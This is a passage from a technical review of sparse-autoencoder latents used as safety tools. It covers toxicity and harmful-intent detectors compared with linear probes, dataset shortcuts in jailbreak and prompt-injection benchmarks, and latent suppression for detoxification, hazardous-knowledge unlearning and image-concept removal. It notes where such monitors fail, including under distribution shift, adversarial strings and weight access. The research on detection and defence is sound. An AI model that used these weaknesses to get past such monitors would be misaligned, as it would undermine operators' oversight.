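The rule that any latent can trigger a flag makes false alarms more common as the list grows. Suppose each latent fires on 2% of clean texts and 30% of toxic ones, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $K$ latents fires on a clean text is $1-(1-0.02)^K$, and the same formula with 0.30 gives the recall:

| Latents in the list | Clean texts flagged | Toxic texts flagged |
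|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 99.9% |

If ten latents each flag 2% of clean text and fire independently, a detector that flags any text activating at least one of them will flag 18% of clean text. Going from ten latents to twenty raises recall by less than 3 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 15. Real latents are not independent, since a text full of swearing may activate several at once. The detector's false alarm rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all ten fired on the same clean texts, to 20%, if no two ever fired on the same one, so the 18% figure is close to the worst case.

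Long texts cause a similar problem, because taking the maximum over more tokens gives a latent more chances to misfire. If a latent misfires on one token in 10,000, again independently, it fires somewhere in 2% of clean texts that are 200 tokens long and in 18% of those that are 2,000 tokens long. A list that works on short comments could flag far too many articles. Raising $\epsilon$ above zero would remove the weakest activations, but the detector would then miss some toxic texts that activate the latents only weakly.

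### Latents against linear probes

Logistic regression on the latents avoids some of these problems. It can give a reliable latent more weight and flag content based on weak latents only when several are active together. Such a classifier is usually called an SAE probe, and the competing method is a linear probe on the raw activations.

Some results support using latents to detect harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites SAE probes by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) that reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) above 0.8 on safety-related text classification. Fomin got a similar score on jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) when the training and test texts came from the same dataset.

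In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI tested latents on actual moderation categories. They ran GPT-4o on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Their SAE had 512,000 latents. The SAE probe took each latent's maximum activation over the passage and used the 1,000 latents that differed most between the two classes. The probe on raw activations used only the last token.

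The SAE probe beat the raw probe on both harassment and violence. For harassment, with all the training data, even 10 latents gave competitive results, which agrees with the short lists that sufficed in *Qwen-Scope*. Tillman and Mossing also tested "prompted probing", which adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question. This worked best with little training data and about as well as the SAE probe with a lot, but it requires running the model on extra text. They recommend SAE probes when that would take too much computation and an SAE has already been trained.

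Tillman and Mossing also tested generalisation for both harassment and violence. They trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, then trained on single messages and tested on conversations. In two of these four comparisons, the SAE probe matched a raw probe on the familiar texts but did worse on the unfamiliar ones. The losses were clearest when the language changed. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best method.

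Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents improve classification on 113 datasets. Most were unrelated to moderation, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players. They expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, because a classifier that chooses among meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead than one that can use every dimension of the activations. They therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels.

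Most of the experiments compared two toolkits. One contained five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and the other also contained SAE probes. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score from each toolkit and compared the two on test data. Choosing by validation score matters because someone who tries dozens of SAEs and reports the best test score will find an advantage by luck. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were rare, either. Noisy labels make validation scores unreliable, so for those the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

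They also changed the type of text between training and testing, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression, partly because some used irrelevant latents. A probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" used one latent for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. On this task and one other, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052.

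In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar comparison on harmful intent, which is closer to what a chatbot's operator needs to detect. They trained on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless instructions from another dataset, and disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also made harmless prompts from harmful-looking text, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

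A linear probe was nearly perfect even on that test. A single latent could not fit the training data, but a set of about 20 fit it and also worked on new examples of the same kind. The set did distinctly worse out of distribution. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe too did significantly worse out of distribution, so some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error. After this project and others like it, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

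### Why the results disagree

The three studies that compared latents with probes differed in what they tested and in how strong the rival was:

| Study | What the classifier detects | Tokens the SAE probe uses | Rival without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment and violence in labelled passages, plus two other tasks | All, by taking the maximum | Linear probe on the last token |
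| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied labels | The last one, in the main tests | Best of five kinds of classifier |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent, with and without jailbreaks | Several options; the maximum was generally best | Linear probe |

Pooling, the way a classifier combines tokens, explains much of the success in the OpenAI study. If an insult occurs early in a long passage, the activation at the last token may hardly reflect it, while the maximum of an insult latent across the passage preserves it. Each coordinate of the raw activations, by contrast, mixes many concepts, so its highest value may come from an unrelated word, and taking maxima of raw coordinates gave Tillman and Mossing little or no benefit. On film reviews, where they think the last token already summarises the sentiment, taking the maximum hurt the SAE probe when there was little training data.

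However, a raw probe can also use the whole passage, as the production probe for Gemini does. An SAE probe that uses every token has an unfair advantage over a raw probe that uses only one. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAE probes on several tokens at once, and the apparent gain disappeared when they improved the baseline. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times in this way. Tillman and Mossing found a real advantage over a last-token probe, but it may not hold against a probe that also uses the whole passage.

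The amount of labelled data explains less. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probe did best with a lot of data and fell behind prompted probing when data was scarce. The 10% result in *Qwen-Scope* compares the classifier only with itself, so it doesn't show that latents beat other methods when data is scarce. The one direct test across many datasets, by Kantamneni and colleagues, found no average advantage for latents at any training-set size from 2 to 1,024. A moderation team with 200 labelled examples should therefore train a linear probe alongside the latent classifier and keep whichever does better on validation data.

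Changes in the type of text are the most consistent problem for latents, and all three studies found at least some loss there. The task itself probably contributes. An insult usually involves particular words, and a few latents can cover many of them. Harmful intent depends on how the parts of a request fit together. For example, a dangerous sentence is harmless inside a request to count its words. Smith and colleagues mention two possible explanations: the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so the linear probe works by combining many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn.

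*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations whose true features were known. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Language model activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than this synthetic setup.

Sparsity also affects single latents and SAE probes differently. Weng and colleagues found that SAEs with many active latents contained few or no latents specific to safety topics. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with more active latents. A detector made of one or two readable latents needs each of them to match a concept closely, whereas a probe on 128 latents can combine latents that each capture part of the concept. The probe is then less readable, which undercuts the reason for using an SAE.

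### Latents that recognise the dataset

A detector can also score well by recognising where a text came from. If all harmful training prompts came from a collection of role-play jailbreaks and all harmless ones from office emails, a latent that fires on email headers would separate them almost perfectly without any connection to harm. Smith and colleagues had this problem because their harmful and harmless datasets differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The latents helped them notice the differences, which they removed before running the final comparison.

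Fomin measured how much this inflates test scores for detecting attacks on AI systems, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other data that a system processes). The numbers therefore don't apply directly to toxic comments. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the label right just by recognising the dataset.

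In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. For a linear probe on raw activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Some of the fall could come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, which may not share a scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by as much as 25 points. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B detected 99% of the attacks and the one for a small Qwen model detected none, although both had looked nearly perfect in cross-validation.

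SAE probes had the same problem. On Llama, they reached an AUROC of 0.838 with the dataset left out, compared with 0.912 for the raw probe. Average accuracy was 74.5% against 81.8%, but one dataset, with malicious instructions embedded in emails, code and tables, accounts for about 5 points of the 7-point gap. The SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets in the comparison. On Gemma-3-27B, it was more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 68.3%. So the poor results for latents in earlier studies may not apply to every model and SAE.

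To find the latents responsible for dataset-specific performance, Fomin compared each latent's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ was missing from training:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the latent keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. If its weight is 2.0 in the full classifier and drops to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, the retention is 0.03, and nearly all of the latent's usefulness depended on that dataset. Fomin called a latent a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% to 56% across thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

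Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a ranking based on firing rates over the whole collection, like the one in *Qwen-Scope*, could select them. *Qwen-Scope* also chose and tested its classifier's latents on texts from the same collection, so its English F1 has the same weakness as ordinary cross-validation. Testing on sources not used to choose the latents would show how much of that score remains.

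But removing the shortcuts did not solve the problem. When Fomin deleted the 14 latents from the Llama classifier's input, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points on a scale of 100, because other latents carried overlapping information. On Gemma, removing 22 latents raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from its latents and 89.1% from the raw activations, so information about the source is spread widely in both.

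Shortcuts matter more when latents are used to explain a flag. The usual explanation lists the latents with the largest products $z_j w_j$, the latent's value times its weight, so a reviewer could be told that a message is suspicious because it looks like an email. Fomin multiplied each product by the latent's retention, which moved shortcuts down the list. This changed the top 20 for 98% of sampled prompts. No human reviewers have yet compared the two kinds of list, and neither explains why the language model itself would comply or refuse.

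### What a toxicity probe responds to

Linear probes can also rely on simple cues, although their weights don't show which ones. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity probe on pairs of sentences, one toxic and one rewritten to remove the toxicity while keeping the topic. They then traced the probe's score back through Gemma-2-2B using cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the output of a layer's feed-forward part from latents in that layer and earlier ones.

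Two latents in the first layer carried most of the signal that individual latents could explain. One fires on insults to someone's intelligence or sanity and was active in about half of the prompts. The other fires on strong swear words and slurs. Palit and colleagues chose paired sentences so that the probe would capture harmful intent instead of topical keywords. But a rewrite that removes toxicity usually removes the insults and swear words, so these remain an easy way to tell the two versions apart. AxBench is consistent with this, since a classifier that counted words did nearly as well there as a probe.

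A detector that depends on such cues would probably flag a news report that quotes an insult and miss a politely worded threat. To correct this, the training data would need quoted insults labeled harmless and threats without offensive words, rather than more pairs of the same kind. Smith and colleagues did something similar when they included harmless requests about dangerous text.

The same study tested whether the latents behind the toxicity score also affect what the model writes. For each prompt, the researchers identified the latents that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the most likely next token. Deleting the latents that contributed only to the score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Deleting those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and lowered the score by 0.7. Deleting those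 that contributed to both lowered the score by 66 points and changed the next token in 38% of prompts.

So a good detector can depend largely on latents that have little effect on the model's next word. The experiment covers one token per prompt and doesn't measure whether a full reply becomes less toxic. Still, deleting the latents behind this probe's toxicity score could greatly lower the score without changing the model's next word.

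## Suppressing or deleting harmful latents

Setting a harmful latent to zero is the mildest way to suppress it, and in experiments so far it has had a modest effect or none. Studies that removed more harmful text or knowledge either pushed the latent far below zero or subtracted its direction at every token. Both edits can damage harmless behaviour more than zeroing does, and many of the studies barely checked for this damage.

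### What each edit does to an activation

Let $z_i$ be the latent's value and $d_i$ its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Four kinds of edit change the activation $x$ while the model runs:

$$\text{deletion:}\quad x' = x - z_i\,d_i$$

$$\text{clamping to } {-c}\text{:}\quad x' = x - (z_i + c)\,d_i \quad \text{if } z_i > 0$$

$$\text{constant subtraction:}\quad x' = x - \alpha\,d_i$$

$$\text{projection:}\quad x' = x - (d_i^{\top}x)\,d_i$$

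Projection removes $x$'s entire component along the direction, whether or not the latent fired. A fifth kind of edit permanently changes the model's weights.

When $z_i = 0$, the deletion formula gives $x' = x$, so deletion changes the activations only at tokens where the latent fires. It therefore has the same false positives and false negatives as a detector that flags every latent activation above zero.

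The invented threat latent from the three-dimensional example shows how the edits differ. Each entry is the change along the threat direction:

| Message | Latent value | Deletion | Clamping to −5 | Constant subtraction, α = 5 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 2.0 | −2.0 | −7.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Film synopsis (false alarm) | 1.2 | −1.2 | −6.2 | −5.0 | −1.2 |
| Football message | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0 |
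| Polite thanks | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 | +0.6 |

Deletion makes a smaller edit for a weak false alarm than for a strong hit, because the size of the edit equals the latent's value. Clamping to a negative value mostly loses this advantage, with an edit of 6.2 for the synopsis and 7.0 for the threat. Constant subtraction changes all four messages equally. Projection also changes the polite message, because that message's activation points slightly away from the threat direction.

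In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 0.5% of the activations of their best toxicity latents were above zero in two small language models. At that rate, deletion changes fewer than 5 tokens in 1,000, while constant subtraction changes all 1,000.

An edit to one token can still affect the tokens after it, because later tokens draw on its activations through attention. Gao and colleagues measured this spread at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They deleted one latent at a time and recorded the change $\Delta$ in the model's score for every entry in its vocabulary, at 16 positions starting from the edited token. With $V$ vocabulary entries and $T$ positions, the share of scores that effectively changed is

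$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

This measure is 100% if every score moves by the same amount and close to 0% if only one score moves. Deleting a latent gave 10 to 14%, compared with about 60% for deleting one raw coordinate of the residual stream. Deleting a latent is therefore much narrower than an arbitrary edit, although 10% of GPT-2's roughly 800,000 scores over 16 positions is still about 80,000. The measure doesn't show whether any of these changes would alter the text the model produces.

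Timing also limits deletion. If a profanity latent fires on the swear word itself, it becomes active only after the model has written the word and processed it as input. Deleting the latent at that point may prevent a second swear word, but preventing the first would require a latent that fires on the tokens leading up to it.

### Profanity and toxic text

Goyal and colleagues tested how much suppressing latents reduces toxic text from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. To find toxicity latents, they fed each model a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and took the latents that fired most strongly or on the most tokens. They read the Neuronpedia descriptions and discarded irrelevant latents, which left three to eight per layer. Latents chosen by the number of tokens they fired on worked better than those chosen by how strongly they fired.

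The models wrote continuations of up to 20 tokens for 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. The Detoxify classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers compared deletion with constant subtraction at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5, where a strength of 1 means subtracting the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data. They had first tried scaling by the average activation, but it was close to zero and too weak to reduce toxicity meaningfully.

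Deletion lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, reduced it more in both models. Constant subtraction was far more effective than deletion. At strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, subtracting a single latent at layer 5 brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero. Gemma's fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and at strengths of 1.5 and above it was lower than with any of the five rival methods, which included prompting and fine-tuning. These results are for whichever latent reduced toxicity most on the test prompts, so they somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, although the team tuned at least one of the rival methods in a similar way.

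The fluency scores make the GPT-2 result much less impressive. GPT-4o-mini rated 250 continuations for fluency, and it rated almost all of GPT-2's as incoherent under constant subtraction at strengths of 1.5 and above, including those that nearly eliminated toxicity. Gemma's fluency stayed about the same as without steering. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger size or different SAE design could explain this, but they didn't test either explanation.

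They also measured general ability on standard benchmarks, with the latents deleted and with constant subtraction at the highest strength. GPT-2's largest drop was about 6%, on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and Gemma's was about 2%. The researchers conclude that the models' knowledge and reasoning survived. But GPT-2 kept most of its scores at a strength where it could hardly write a coherent sentence. Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, so they can miss severe damage to a model's writing.

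Two conditional versions applied the subtraction only when a latent's activation exceeded a threshold. The per-input version edits every token of a text if any token triggers the latent, while the per-token version edits only the tokens that do. On GPT-2, the per-token version left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the per-input version. This could be partly because a latent that fires on an insult triggers an edit too late to prevent that insult, whereas the per-input version also edits tokens that don't trigger the latent. On Gemma, the per-token version at layer 20 was the best conditional method and almost as effective as constant subtraction.

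A larger dictionary made suppression less effective. With about 65,000 latents instead of 16,000, Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average, because the larger SAE had split the toxic concepts into several narrower latents. Subtracting the combined directions of all the toxic latents reduced the difference to 0.01. Suppressing one well-labelled latent in a large dictionary may therefore miss others that represent parts of the same concept.

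The main tests don't show how the edits affect ordinary conversation, because the fluency ratings come from continuations of toxic prompts. The closest check asked the chat version of Gemma questions such as where a swear word comes from or why slurs are harmful. The researchers read the replies and found that the model answered much as before, except that the per-token version of the edit censored or garbled some of the offensive words. They call this the ideal outcome. It probably is for a general chatbot, but not for a moderator who asks which slurs a rule covers and needs to be able to read them.

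### A latent trained to detect and steer

Goyal and colleagues had to search a finished dictionary for toxicity latents. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, reserved one latent for the purpose and trained it with labels. Their SAE has 24,576 latents and reconstructs the output of a feed-forward module in Llama 3 8B. The training objective adds a second term to the usual reconstruction error:

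$$L = \frac{\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2} + \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(h_0),\,y\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the reserved latent's value before the activation function, $y$ is the toxicity label of the text, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the prediction matches the label. Every token gets the label of the whole text, on the assumption that the effect of unrelated tokens averages out. The second term is the logistic regression loss, so the latent's encoder weights form a linear probe. The reconstruction term trains the latent's decoder direction, which serves as the steering vector.

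The latent's activation rose steadily with the toxicity of the text, including on ToxicChat, a dataset the team had not trained on. The researchers also built decision trees on the latents and counted the nodes each tree needed to reach an F1 of 0.9. Trees built on SCAR needed up to 98% fewer nodes than trees built on an SAE trained without labels. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary linear probe for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the SAE adds anything to detection.

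To steer the model, Härle and colleagues multiply $h_0$ by $\alpha$ and skip the activation function. Setting $\alpha = -100$ reduced toxicity in continuations of RealToxicityPrompts by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for the most toxic prompts. These are relative changes in scores from Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, so they are not comparable with the absolute changes that Goyal and colleagues report.

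This edit has no threshold, so it is not self-limiting, and it can even push harmless tokens toward toxicity. A toxic token with $h_0 = 1$ gets a latent value of −100, but a harmless token with $h_0 = -1$ gets +100, the same value the toxic token would get from a setting meant to increase toxicity. Average toxicity still fell, but leaving negative values unchanged would avoid this problem.

Several published examples show how much a toxicity score can miss. In one, the prompt demeans a woman for how she dresses. The unmodified model repeats a slur, while the steered model tells her she will get plenty of attention from the men she wants it from. The score drops from 0.95 to 0.06, although the reply is still insulting.

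The team tested general ability on eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA, which requires the model to write an answer. Scores hardly changed at any steering strength. The same was true at $\alpha = 1$, even though SCAR replaces the module's output with the SAE's reconstruction and so loses the reconstruction error. The study doesn't measure over-refusal or the quality of ordinary chat replies.

The same steering factors had a very different effect on the SAE trained without labels. Toxicity fell at every setting, even those meant to raise it, and benchmark scores dropped sharply. The output turned out to be single characters repeated over and over, which Perspective API had rated as non-toxic. On toxicity score alone, this broken model would have ranked as the better of the two. The steering factor may have caused part of the failure, since multiplying an ordinary latent by 100 could be too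 strong.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

A correct answer about growing a dangerous virus is harmful because of the knowledge it conveys, rather than how it is written, as with a toxic reply. Machine unlearning tries to remove such knowledge from a trained model while leaving everything else in place. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with SAE latents in two small Gemma chat models.

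The researchers took their questions from the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Because a model can get one in four questions right by guessing, they kept only those it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

They began with one latent at layer 9 of that model and one question, about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The latent fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and it was most active on the correct answer, option A. They then clamped it to different values:

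| Value of the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | None; the probability of A stays above 0.99 |
| Down to −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | The probability of A falls and that of C rises |
| −18 to −20 | The probability of C is above 0.99 |

Deleting the latent had no noticeable effect on the answer. With the latent at −20, the model was as sure of a wrong answer as it had been of the right one, which is different from no longer knowing the answer. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the options. A model that had forgotten the answer should get at most six orders right by chance. Farrell and colleagues say they don't know whether making a model guess is easier or more desirable than giving it a consistent wrong answer.

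For a broader test on gemma-2-2b-it, they discarded latents that fired on more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they fired on texts about dangerous biology, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 to a negative value wherever they were active. Clamping to a fixed value caused fewer side effects than multiplying activations by a negative number, especially when several latents were changed.

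They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on dangerous texts and preserves them on ordinary ones. Both methods could lower WMDP accuracy by similar amounts. The SAE method reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but seemed to cause a smaller increase in prediction error on ordinary web text. They conclude that the SAE method has similar or larger side effects, and that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve to match RMU.

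These side-effect measurements leave out the subjects where the edit is most likely to reduce accuracy. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and covered American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which the team chose because they were unrelated to biology. But the latent in the first experiment responds to natural selection, a school topic, so the edit is more likely to damage answers about biology than about history. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that CUT, its own fine-tuning method, reduced accuracy on closely related subjects such as introductory virology. SAE methods need to be tested on closely related subjects too before anyone can call them precise.

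Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' own directions mattered. They used the original latents to decide when to intervene but added the directions of randomly chosen latents. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to predictions on ordinary text, so the specific directions helped. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well. The latents in that model may have served mainly to detect when to intervene, and almost any large vector would then have disrupted the answer. An operator with a detector that good could instead block the request and show the user a clear refusal.

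#### A reply with a higher threshold

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, changed two things and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their first method, Clamp Prime, raises the firing threshold slightly above zero to avoid edits triggered by very weak activations. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses the biology latents only as triggers. When one of them exceeds the threshold, the method clamps a different latent, labelled as related to refusal, to a large negative value. They ran both on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, using all 1,273 biology questions and 725 MMLU questions from the same four subjects:

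| Method | Dangerous biology (WMDP) | Other subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp brought accuracy on dangerous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered accuracy on other subjects the most. RMU removed slightly less dangerous knowledge and didn't lower accuracy on other subjects. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two effects by multiplying the share of useful knowledge that a method keeps by the share of dangerous knowledge that it removes, counting only accuracy above chance. Refusal Clamp scores 0.823 on this measure, RMU 0.807 and Clamp Prime 0.796. These are the best results from a search over settings, so the small differences don't establish a clear winner. An operator who gives ordinary users more weight than this measure does could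 reasonably prefer RMU.

The name Refusal Clamp is misleading, because a negative clamp pushes the model away from whatever the refusal latent represents. Khoriaty and colleagues tested robustness on only one question, searching for a string of characters that would force the model to give a dangerous answer. The attack worked on the unmodified model but failed against both RMU and Refusal Clamp, which kept producing gibberish. This fits the explanation that a large vector disrupts the answer once the biology latents detect the topic. However, they point out that stronger attacks have broken other unlearning methods, including RMU.

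The harmless questions again include almost no biology. Human ageing comes closest, and the team notes that its choice of latents may slightly inflate the SAE scores on such subjects. The team selected latents that separate dangerous from safe biology, while RMU's only examples of what to preserve were general Wikipedia text.

### Editing the weights

All of these edits except RMU and the other fine-tuning methods run as extra code alongside the model. Farrell and colleagues note that the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the code. Suppressing latents can therefore protect a model that users reach through a company's servers, but not one that they can download.

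A permanent edit would avoid this weakness. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, demonstrated one on image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten kinds of object. He trained an SAE on the activations just before the final layer and used a latent's decoder direction to shrink that layer's weights:

$$w'_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\max\big(0,\;1-\alpha\,\lvert d_j\rvert\big)$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects coordinate $j$ of the activation to class $k$, and $d_j$ is the size of the decoder direction along that coordinate. With $\alpha = 1$, a coordinate with $d_j = 0.8$ loses 80% of its weight, and one with $d_j = 0.1$ loses 10%. The formula doesn't contain the latent's value, so the edit affects every image that uses these coordinates, whether or not the latent fires.

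Suppressing the main latent for churches reduced the model's accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. Steering the activations with the same latent had a similar effect, so the weight edit's advantage is that it is permanent. As Flovik increased the strength, accuracy on churches stayed stable at first and then dropped sharply, much as the answer to the bat question changed only once the clamp was well below zero. A trial at low strength can therefore show neither the benefit nor the damage of a stronger edit.

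Another latent responded to towers, which appear in pictures of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, presumably because the model can also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly. No one could have predicted from the label "tower" alone that accuracy would fall most on petrol pumps. Flovik detected this because he measured accuracy on every class, which checks harmless behaviour more completely than any of the text studies above did.

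That check is easier with ten classes than with everything a chatbot might be asked. SALVE also edits only the classifier's last layer, so the edited model stops predicting the church class but may still represent churches internally. Flovik leaves language models to future work, and a permanent edit for moderation would need to change the text a model generates over many tokens, not just a single class prediction.

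### Image generators

Suppression is useful in image generation, where operators want to prevent nudity, copyrighted characters or the styles of living artists. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an image. The text prompt guides each step through cross-attention, which connects the words to parts of the image. Operators can therefore apply an SAE to the encoded prompt before cross-attention or to the image activations after it.

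*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses SAE latents to intervene in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It places an SAE between two cross-attention blocks, using one block for styles and another for objects. At each denoising step, the activations form a 16 by 16 grid, and each position holds 1,280 numbers that correspond to one patch of the picture. The same SAE covers all the steps and was trained on activations from 50 of them.

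To find latents for a concept $c$, such as the cartoon style, they score every latent at every step $t$:

$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i(t, c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t, \text{not } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, \text{not } c)}$$

Here $\mu_i(t, c)$ is the latent's average activation at step $t$ on pictures with the concept. The original formula also adds a small constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose that at step 30 a latent accounts for 4% of all latent activity on cartoons and 0.5% on other pictures, so its score is 0.035. If it accounts for 1% on both at step 80, its score there is zero. Most latents score close to zero, and the method selects the ones that score above a cutoff chosen for each concept.

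The edit applies only where a selected latent is more active than its average over the validation pictures:

$$z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i(t, c)\,z_i, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

If the latent's average on cartoons is 2 and its current value is 3, then $\gamma = -1$ changes it to −6. SAeUron pushes latents below zero, as Farrell and colleagues had to do in language models, and it also preserves the reconstruction error. At each timestep, it edits only the patches where the latent is above its average. Removing a dog from a picture of a lawn should therefore mostly affect the patches that contain the dog, although later layers can spread the change to other patches.

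Cywiński and Deja evaluated the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They report state-of-the-art removal that preserves the model's general performance. They also found that one SAE can remove several concepts at once, and that adversarial prompts are less able to bring back the removed concepts than under other methods. They attribute this partly to fine-tuning, which often hides a concept without removing it.

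UnlearnCanvas is a favourable setting for an SAE because the image generator had been fine-tuned on exactly the styles and objects to be removed, and the 81,600 prompts used to train the SAEs combined those same styles and objects. The dictionary was therefore very likely to contain latents for them. An SAE trained on general pictures may have no clean latent for a particular kind of prohibited content, just as the SAE that best reconstructed Qwen's activations had no usable safety latents.

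*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) applies the SAE to the encoded prompt. *SAEmnesia* (2025) describes this method as effective but potentially vulnerable to adversarial attacks that exploit deeper parts of the image generator. The encoded prompt is edited before image generation begins, so the edit cannot respond to prohibited content that appears during later steps.

*SAEmnesia* also criticises SAeUron because training without labels can spread one concept over several latents, making it harder to remove. It proposes training the SAE with supervision, much as SCAR does for toxicity. This criticism helps the paper's case for its own competing method, but Goyal and colleagues found the same kind of splitting in Gemma's larger dictionary.

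Styles and objects are also easier targets than nudity. A benchmark can check whether a picture still contains a dog, and removing a dog by mistake does little harm. For nudity, an operator would need to know how many explicit pictures the model still produces from prompts written to elicit them, and whether it can still draw swimmers, classical statues and medical illustrations. The operator can't learn either from a high score on UnlearnCanvas.

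## Amplifying refusal latents

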